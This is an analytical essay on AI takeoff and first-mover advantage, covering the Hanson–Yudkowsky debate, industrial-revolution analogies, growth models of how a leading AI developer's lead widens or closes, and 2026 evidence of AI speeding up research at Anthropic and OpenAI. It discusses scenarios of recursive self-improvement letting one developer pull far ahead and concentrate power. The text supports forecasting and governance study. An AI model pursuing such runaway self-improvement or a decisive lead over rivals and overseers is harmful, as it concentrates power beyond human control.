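In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson said that Edinburgh gained something from being part of the start of the industrial revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, he said, but its parts needed one another and a large economy to build things in.

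This history is more reassuring if an AI developer resembles a mill owner than if it resembles a country or a continent. No mill owner used the steam engine to rule other countries, but Britain led its neighbours for about a century, and European states together came to rule much of the world. An AI company that depends on many suppliers and customers is more like the mill owner, while one whose AI systems could do most of what an economy does on their own would be more like Europe.

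### The gap with Asia

Industry spread much more slowly to Asia. In Maddison's estimates, British income per person was about three times China's in 1820, nine times in 1913 and fifteen times in 1950. China began to catch up quickly only after 1978. Steam engines and power looms were on sale during that time, and British engineers were willing to install them, so nobody in Asia had to reinvent the machines.

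In 1876 a British firm opened a short railway near Shanghai without the Chinese government's consent. The government bought it and had the track torn up the following year. Britain had forced trading rights on China in two wars, so officials had reasons to fear foreign railways, but the country went without a technology that anyone could inspect.

India did get industrial machinery. Bombay had cotton mills from the 1850s, and by 1900 India had one of the largest rail networks in the world. But India was under British rule, and it bought most of its locomotives from British factories instead of learning to make them. When the colonial government put a duty on imported cotton cloth in 1896, it put an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills so that Lancashire's mills would not lose sales.

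Cheap labour also made some machines a bad investment. Robert Allen, an economic historian, argues that early spinning machines paid for themselves in Britain because wages there were high, and would not have done so in India. Identical equipment also gave very different results in different countries. Gregory Clark compared cotton mills around the world in 1910 and found that one worker in New England did as much as nearly six in India, China or Japan. Historians still disagree about why output per worker differed so much.

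Japan stayed independent, and after 1868 its government set out to industrialise. It hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and opened the country's first railway in 1872. Even so, Japanese incomes did not pass British ones until about 1980.

An advance can be open to everyone and still leave most of the world behind for generations if people lack the capital, institutions or political freedom to use it. Hanson makes much the same point about the next transition in *Flexible Law Wins*. He expects large inequalities between places, and thinks the location of the technology's inputs and customers will matter more than where it originates. Flexible law may matter most, because if the change takes only about five years, a country that spends years consulting before it amends a regulation will miss most of it.

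### How much a few cases can show

Yudkowsky thought Hanson put far too much weight on a few events. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he contrasted these events with students' homework. If a student keeps predicting that she will finish ten days early and keeps finishing one day early, she will probably do so again. The many past cases resemble the next one as closely as they resemble one another. Brains, hunting, farming and industry have much less in common, and self-improving AI may differ from all of them.

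Yudkowsky also objected that the forecaster chooses which cases to count. He argued that one could just as well group AI with the origin of life and the moment when human design began to outpace evolution, and conclude that people who expect continuity look foolish afterwards. He called such disputes over which cases to compare "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes.

*The Weak Inside View* (2008) gives the example of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend. If minds that ran a million times as fast took over from them, chips should improve faster, however steady the trend had been.

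Hanson replied that he had never rested his case on one projection and had answered Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He thought reasoning from the inside was weaker than it looked because it relied on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and he wanted to see how well past predictions based on them had turned out. He saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he wrote that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to hold or to ignore the ones we can see.

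Hanson's own forecasts show how much the answer depends on which past cases are used. Based on how many times the economy doubled in each growth mode, he thought the next transition was already overdue, or due by about 2075 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he based his forecast on past progress within AI research and put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. Progress since then has made that estimate look much too long.

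The data are also thin. Hanson replaced older guesses for the two million years of hunting with two population estimates, and most of the early output figures are inferred from population. A researcher who had modelled long-run growth wrote in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument.

Economic growth may not have had separate modes. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This looks more like continuous acceleration, which ended around 1975, than a jump from one steady rate to another. Hanson had tested a simple curve of this kind and found that it missed the data by 10% on average, compared with 1.8% for his four exponentials. But four exponentials can fit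 almost anything, and one of his, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious purpose except to smooth the transition to industry.

This leaves a comparison of three events, in which the human takeover was more lopsided than farming or industry. That is some evidence that an advance spreads further when others can copy it, but too little to show that the next first mover will gain less than Britain did.

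### Private code and very fast growth

A reader commenting on Hanson's 2008 forecast pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, because people can usually work out how a tool was made. A company that keeps its code on its own server gives outsiders much less to examine. Foragers could watch a harvest, and Slater could memorise the design of a spinning frame, but nobody can memorise the weights of a large AI model.

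In the 2011 debate, Hanson argued that companies put up with leaks because they benefit from other companies' leaks. A firm that moves to Silicon Valley knows that employees will leave and take what they have learned with them. He made an exception for technology with a strong and immediate military use, which a country at war would be wise to keep to itself.

In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he wrote that a local takeoff would require one venture to stop all others from using its key innovation throughout the explosive period. He found this very unlikely because large parts of the world had "exploded together" in past transitions. That description fits industry, but it is hard to reconcile with his own account of human origins, in which a few thousand people replaced nearly everybody else.

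Hanson's own method raises a further difficulty, which is the speed of the next transition. If growth speeds up by another factor of 60 to 250, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double every three weeks to three months. The figure depends heavily on the model. His preferred version gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while his four-exponential model gives anything from under three weeks to four years. By 2023 he was writing of a doubling every few months or faster.

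At today's growth rates, an economy one year behind another is about 5% smaller. If both doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times smaller. Hanson's argument about generations assumes that latecomers catch on within a fixed fraction of a doubling time, so copying speeds up along with growth, which would limit this gap. The history of industry gives little support for the idea that this fraction is small. On Christiano's figures, world output doubled five times between 1765 and 1975, and China was still far behind in 1975. At one doubling a month, five doublings would take five months, but a country that first had to build power stations or pass new laws could easily need longer.

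## How a lead widens or closes

The capability gap can grow even when the lag stays constant, as in the earlier example of a follower seven days behind. To calculate the gap, let A be the leader's capability, F the follower's, and L the lag. Capability here means something countable, such as how much research a developer's AI systems can do in a day, so twice the number means twice the work.

### A constant lag

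Suppose the leader's capability grows at a constant rate g, meaning that it multiplies by e^g every year, where e is about 2.718. The follower is where the leader was L years ago, so

A / F = e^(gL)

If the follower lags by four months and capability doubles every year (g = 0.69), the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower. The leader is 2.5 times as capable if capability doubles every three months (g = 2.8), and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month (g = 8.3).

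The formula is much older than the debate about AI. Nelson and Phelps used it in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966) to explain why education matters for growth. Well-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner than less-educated ones. In the paper's first model, education shortens a fixed delay between the discovery of a technique and its use. The technology in use improves at the same rate as the best available technology, however long the delay. Nelson and Phelps found this model unsatisfactory because people should adopt a technique sooner when they have more to gain from it.

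*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines three trends that give a rough idea of g in AI. The compute used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements after training were worth roughly another factor of three. Together, these had the same effect as training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. At 30-fold a year, a four-month lag means a 3.1-fold gap in this "effective compute".

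Effective compute is an input, so having 3.1 times as much doesn't make the leader's model 3.1 times as useful. How large a gap looks also depends on the scale. On a test where each doubling of capability adds one point, the leads of 1.26, 2.5 and 16 times become 0.3, 1.3 and 4 points. The gap still widens as growth speeds up, but by much less.

### Growth that speeds up

If better AI systems also improve faster, g itself rises. A simple way to write this is

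dA/dt = cA²

where dA/dt is the speed at which A increases and c is a constant. Doubling A makes it increase four times as fast, so its percentage growth rate doubles. The solution is A = 1/(cT), where T is the time left until a "singular point", the date at which the formula gives an infinite value. A follower with lag L has T + L left, so

A / F = (T + L) / T

A leader four months ahead is 1.33 times (16/12) as capable as the follower when the leader is twelve months from the singular point, and 5 times as capable when it is one month away.

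Some models of recursive self-improvement have a singular point, a finite time at which capability becomes infinite. Nothing real becomes infinite, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that anyone who works with these models believes it will. The models may fit well over a large range of capabilities and then fail when some limit begins to bind. Ord thinks the limit most people overlook is generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. If every generation takes three months, there is no singular point, no matter how much better each generation is than the last. Growth towards a singular point requires generation times that shrink towards zero.

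Training runs that take months slow recursive self-improvement. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that more efficient methods also allow shorter training runs, but a developer that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a larger model.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singular point. If dA/dt is proportional to A log A instead of A², the growth rate rises forever, but A is finite on every date. This growth is enough to widen a lead. With a fixed lag of L months, the ratio A/F is the factor by which the leader has grown in the last L months, so it rises whenever that factor is larger than it was for the previous L months. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because a rival only a few months behind could end up in a winner-take-all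 contest.

### Copying

So far the follower has simply repeated the leader's path. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, it copies, and the further behind it is, the more it has to copy. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, gave the follower some growth of its own as well. In the notation used here,

dF/dt = g_F F + σ(A − F)

where g_F is the growth rate the follower would have without copying, g is now the leader's own growth rate, and σ is the speed of copying. A σ of 2 per year means that if the leader stood still and the follower did no research, the gap would halve about every four months.

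If g is larger than g_F, the follower never quite catches up. When it is close behind, it has little to copy and loses ground. When it is far behind, it has a lot to copy and gains ground. In between is a level at which copying exactly makes up for its slower research, and there it settles:

F / A = σ / (σ + g − g_F)

With σ = 2 and a growth difference of 0.5, the follower ends up at 2/2.5, or 80%, of the leader's level. If the leader's loop speeds up until the difference is 4, the follower settles at 2/6, or 33%.

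The lag can shrink even as the follower's level falls relative to the leader's. When g = 0.5, a follower that does no research (g_F = 0) is at 80% of the leader's level, which the leader passed 5.4 months ago. When g = 4, it is at 33%, which the leader passed only 3.3 months ago. Anyone who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

The formula also assumes that a follower copies well from any distance. That is optimistic, since a developer may lack the chips or skills to use a method designed for systems far beyond its own. Benhabib and Spiegel compared it with a version in which copying weakens as the gap grows:

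dF/dt = g_F F + σF(1 − F/A)

In this version, if g − g_F is larger than σ, the follower falls behind for good and F/A goes to zero.

| Growth difference (g − g_F), with σ = 2 | Copying works from any distance | Copying weakens with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Follower settles at 80% | Follower settles at 75% |
| 4 | Follower settles at 33% | Follower falls behind for good |

Benhabib and Spiegel fitted both versions to the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, treating schooling as what makes copying possible, and the second fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They did not regard this as a formal test, since they had estimated the threshold from the same data. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal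 and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly. If AI developers are similar, the followers most at risk of falling further behind are the ones that can't use what they learn, and a modest investment might let some of them start catching up.

σ might not stay at 2 while the leader accelerated, because AI could speed up copying too. It can read papers, rewrite published code for a different system, and test twenty guesses about what a rival did. The follower's final level depends only on how σ compares with g − g_F, so if both rise eightfold, the follower stays at 80%. If σ only doubles while the growth difference rises eightfold, the follower drops to 50%. Some kinds of copying would hardly speed up, because chips would take as long to arrive as before and newly hired engineers would still have to work out their notice periods. The follower also has to copy using weaker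 AI than the leader's, and the leader can lower σ by publishing less.

Copying at a fixed rate σ eventually can't keep up with growth that keeps accelerating. Suppose both developers follow dA/dt = cA² and the follower also copies at rate σ. Research then gives the leader an advantage of c(A − F) in growth rate, while copying adds σ(A − F)/F to the follower's growth rate. Both are proportional to the gap, so the gap cancels out, and the follower grows faster than the leader only while σ is larger than cF, the follower's growth rate from its own research. With σ = 2 per year, the follower catches up until its own research alone would double its capability about every four months. After that, the leader pulls away, even though the follower is improving faster than ever.

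### Returns to research

Whether growth accelerates at all depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Recent models of AI research mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and R the research effort going into it. Then

growth rate of S = δ R^λ S^(−β)

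δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in Henrich's model of Tasmania, is above zero if improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If R grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of S settles at λn/β. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r before any AI does research alone by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown.

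Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. Their effort is R = C × S, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

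The equation dA/dt = cA² is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. More realistic returns don't make a lead smaller at a given distance from the singular point, because growth that accelerates less sharply must already be faster to reach that point on the same date. With λ = 1 and r = 1.5, the ratio (T + L)/T is cubed, and a four-month lag gives a factor of 2.4 at twelve months and 125 at one month.

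Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a more general rule. They define the strength of each link in a loop as the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. If 1% better algorithms make the AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% more capable AI finds new improvements 0.5% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of all the loops, including the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, add up to more than 1. In September 2026 they judged that the total was still below 1 but rising.

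Any of these strengths can change. The links weaken if AI can do most research tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest, if experiments need compute that better ideas can't replace, or if good training data runs short. An acceleration could therefore start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI might become very good at optimising AI research without becoming equally good at other things, so a group with a large lead in AI research might have only a small lead in other areas.

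Treating capability as a quantity of research work has a further problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Ord similarly objects that such models describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. A leader with 16 times the efficiency has 16 times as many AI researchers, which may be worth much less than 16 times the progress, but if its AI can do tasks that the follower's can't,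 the follower may be unable to make up for that however many copies it runs.

### How fast and how far

The research organisation Forethought has published the most detailed estimates of what happens once AI systems do all the research. Eth and Davidson explain the mechanism with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of them would fit into eight months.

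Outside the toy model, they estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation would bring this down to a month or two. Their reason is that training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They expected this to become many millions within a few years. They caution that the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, until efficiency improved.

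After that, r determines how the doubling time changes. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the first five take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even if the doublings continued without end, they would take only about 81 days in total.

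Suppose a follower automates its research four months after the leader and improves along the same path without copying. With r = 0.7, the leader's software is about 7.6 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts. The ratio drops to 2.1 a year after the leader started and to 1.5 after two years, because progress is slowing for both. With r = 3, the leader reaches the limit of software improvement more than a month before the follower starts.

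In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought ran many simulations that varied the initial speed-up, the value of r, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. It estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. If three years' worth came at an even pace over one year, a rival four months behind would lack a year's worth of progress at the earlier rate. If ten years' worth came at an even pace over that year, the rival would lack more than three years' worth.

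The third input is close to guesswork, based on interviews about how much more efficient than a human brain AI could become. When readers objected that the range was too narrow, one of the paper's authors agreed that the uncertainty was far larger than the simulation allowed for and that very dramatic explosions deserved more weight. The estimates of r are weak too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that they rest on poor data and badly specified models. So the 60% and 20% are best read as carefully considered opinions.

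In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two loops besides software that could drive an explosion. In one, AI also designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots also build the chips and the factories that make them. The researchers think these loops could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. They expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, because the developer already has everything it needs. They expect one that involves the whole supply chain to spread power across many countries and industries.

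### Ceilings and lasting leads

A ceiling on progress helps followers catch up. Suppose capability follows an S-shaped curve, doubling every month at first and then leveling off, and the follower stays four months behind the leader. Early on, the leader is about 16 times as capable. When the leader is halfway to the ceiling, the ratio is 8.5. Four months later it is 1.9, and four months after that it is 1.06. The ratio shrinks because each month of lead adds less capability as the leader nears the ceiling.

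The follower catches up only if the leader does nothing to stay ahead. For most of a year in this example, the leader has a large advantage, which it could use against its rival or to start on the next loop. A developer that had exhausted software improvements might by then be designing better chips, which would raise its ceiling above the one the follower was approaching.

A lasting lead doesn't require an r above 1, although many discussions treat r as the number that decides whether one developer pulls away. Consider a case where two developers automate research on the same day with equally good software, but one has twice as much compute and neither learns anything from the other. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, progress slows down for both, but the ratio between their software efficiencies rises towards 2^(r/(1−r)), which is about 5. The developer with more compute keeps this lead until software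 reaches its ceiling, even though there is never an explosion.

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a lasting lead either, even when nothing leaks. If a leader is 12 months from the singular point under dA/dt = cA², a follower with equal compute and software 75% as efficient is 16 months away. With twice the compute, the follower's c doubles and it is only 8 months away, so its software draws level with the leader's after 4 months and then pulls ahead. Acceleration magnifies whichever advantage matters most, and that may not be the head start. Fast copying can also keep a follower close in an explosion, as long as σ rises along with the growth rates.

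### Yudkowsky and Hanson in the same model

Yudkowsky's story of a rival seven days behind combines a very short lag with a σ close to zero and a ceiling far above the starting point. It also requires fast growth, because seven days amount to a hundredfold lead only if capability doubles about once a day. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 3, the eighth doubling takes little more than a day, so a seven-day lead would become enormous once software was a few hundred times as efficient as at the start. With r = 0.7, a seven-day lead would never exceed a factor of about 1.2. The large returns that Yudkowsky expected correspond in this model to an r that stays well above 1 for a long time.

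In the shared scenario that he contrasted with his own, nobody solves 90% of a problem before somebody else has solved 88%. If those figures stand for capability, the follower is at 98% of the leader's level, and σ must be 44 times g − g_F. This could happen if copying is extremely fast. With a growth difference of 0.5, σ would have to be 22, which halves a gap in less than two weeks. It could also happen if the developers' own growth rates are almost equal. With σ at only 2, the growth difference would have to be 0.045.

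Hanson's 2008 arguments mostly support the second way. Many small insights shared across a community add as much to g_F as to g. He allowed for an exception if a few powerful ideas were known to only one project, which would make g much larger than g_F.

His argument about generations fits the first formula, e^(gL), with a lag that shrinks as growth speeds up. If rivals always adopt new methods within a tenth of a doubling time, the leader is never more than 7% ahead, however fast everyone is growing. To keep the lead that small, rivals would have to copy an advance within a year and a half in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but within three days if AI capability doubled every month.

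## How much AI is speeding up AI research

A lag of a few months matters more the faster the leader is improving. For most of 2026, outsiders had to infer the leader's rate of improvement from the models that companies chose to release. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the results of its investigation inside one of the leading developers.

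### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

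METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

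Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores were analyzed. The estimate also depends a good deal on three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 before METR included the newest models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a fifth of that increase would remain without AI, which would put the company at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would then be making Anthropic about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise be.

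An earlier acceleration shows why the cause is hard to identify. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score from any developer began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do much less of the research. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not been training models for those conditions. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace on most benchmarks by itself, at least for a while.

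METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. And the index consists mostly of tasks that a computer can check, which are the easiest to train on. A March 2026 study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

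Readers have to take much of the study on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The published numbers alone are almost as consistent with a modest acceleration as with a doubling. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

### Twelvefold staff, twofold company

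Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, which people answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

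Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the job and no faster at the other half. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the time it used to take, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. If asked only about the half that AI speeds up, the researcher could honestly report working 12 times as fast.

People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the present, but people may well still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for this kind of problem, as well as for its small sample and the way the company had framed its questions.

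A broader survey, which METR (2026) reported in May, suggests that estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Technical workers' median estimate was that AI made them 3 times faster, but that it raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap may arise because the extra tasks they finish are less important.

Counting code is a way to estimate the speedup without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's productivity. For instance, in a simple model where coding takes a fixed half of a researcher's time, eight times the code multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The argument assumes that each line is as useful and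 as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Even if it is right, research as a whole may speed up by less, because more productive researchers still have to share the company's computers.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

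The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has already observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR had drawn a stronger conclusion from the evidence, which was that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

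### What AI does and what people still decide

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about the work itself. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

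Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in research. Between June and October, the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because nobody can grade it automatically. The slower growth is evidence against forecasts that extend the benchmark trend to full automation within about a year. AI could still be speeding up research a lot today, because an agent that fails at half its tasks can save a lot of time when its failures are easy to spot.

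People still supply most of the central ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from, and the news site Infobae (2026) summarised the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said they had come up with the main idea themselves, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, the later phase that shapes a model for particular uses, still credited people with all the ideas they named.

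Anthropic has stated that Claude leads 26% of its model research. Leading research appears to require less autonomy than working alone. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research as a whole by mid-2027 but comes close to full automation only at the end of that year. The 26% figure also fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Even if Claude leads 26% of the projects, its share of the progress could be much smaller if people keep the hardest ones for themselves.

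In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

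### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. The recent model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

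METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would suggest a slowdown.

The figure of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved greatly over that time, but through post-training and reasoning, which this measure does not capture. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of data. Even so, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is hard to explain as noise.

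Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. METR, by contrast, guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Pachocki's company and Anthropic may differ, or the causes may be too intertwined to separate. Pachocki expects AI to contribute more soon. He thinks 2027 could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining like the one in mathematics, because researchers in this field have often missed simple insights for years.

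### Estimates of the returns to research

A doubled pace of research may not last. In Jones's equation, if AI doubles research effort once and effort then grows at its old rate, progress speeds up but gradually returns to its earlier pace, because the easier ideas run out sooner. The acceleration can sustain itself on a fixed amount of compute only if the returns to research, r, are above 1.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's simulations of a software intelligence explosion used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI have also estimated r for other kinds of software, and found a value a little below 1 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good public records. Estimates for image recognition tend to be above 1.

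The estimates vary so much because nobody agrees on how to measure research effort. If software efficiency and effort both grow steadily,

r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

If efficiency triples each year, the estimate of r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, depends on how effort is measured. If effort is the number of researchers, and that grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, r is 2.7. If effort is the compute available for experiments, and that grows fourfold, r is 0.8. A mixture that grows by a factor of 2.5 gives 1.2. These growth factors are only illustrative, but they show that the same record of progress can support a forecast of either explosion or slowdown. The right value of r depends on how much past progress came from researchers' thinking and how much from running experiments on computers.

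### Whether compute would stop the loop

AI can add researchers' labor to AI research much more easily than it can add chips. If progress depends on running experiments, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written here as ε, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let C be compute for experiments and H research labour, human or automated, both set to 1 today and equally important. Research effort is then

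R = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/ε

If ε is below 1 and C stays fixed, R has a ceiling, however large H becomes.

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Most that unlimited research labour can add, with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's research effort |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Fixed compute makes an explosion harder to sustain even if it puts no ceiling on research effort. When the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute (ε) is exactly 1, effort grows only with the square root of research labor (H). Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If better software multiplies automated researchers but not experiments, progress accelerates only when r is above 2, rather than above 1.

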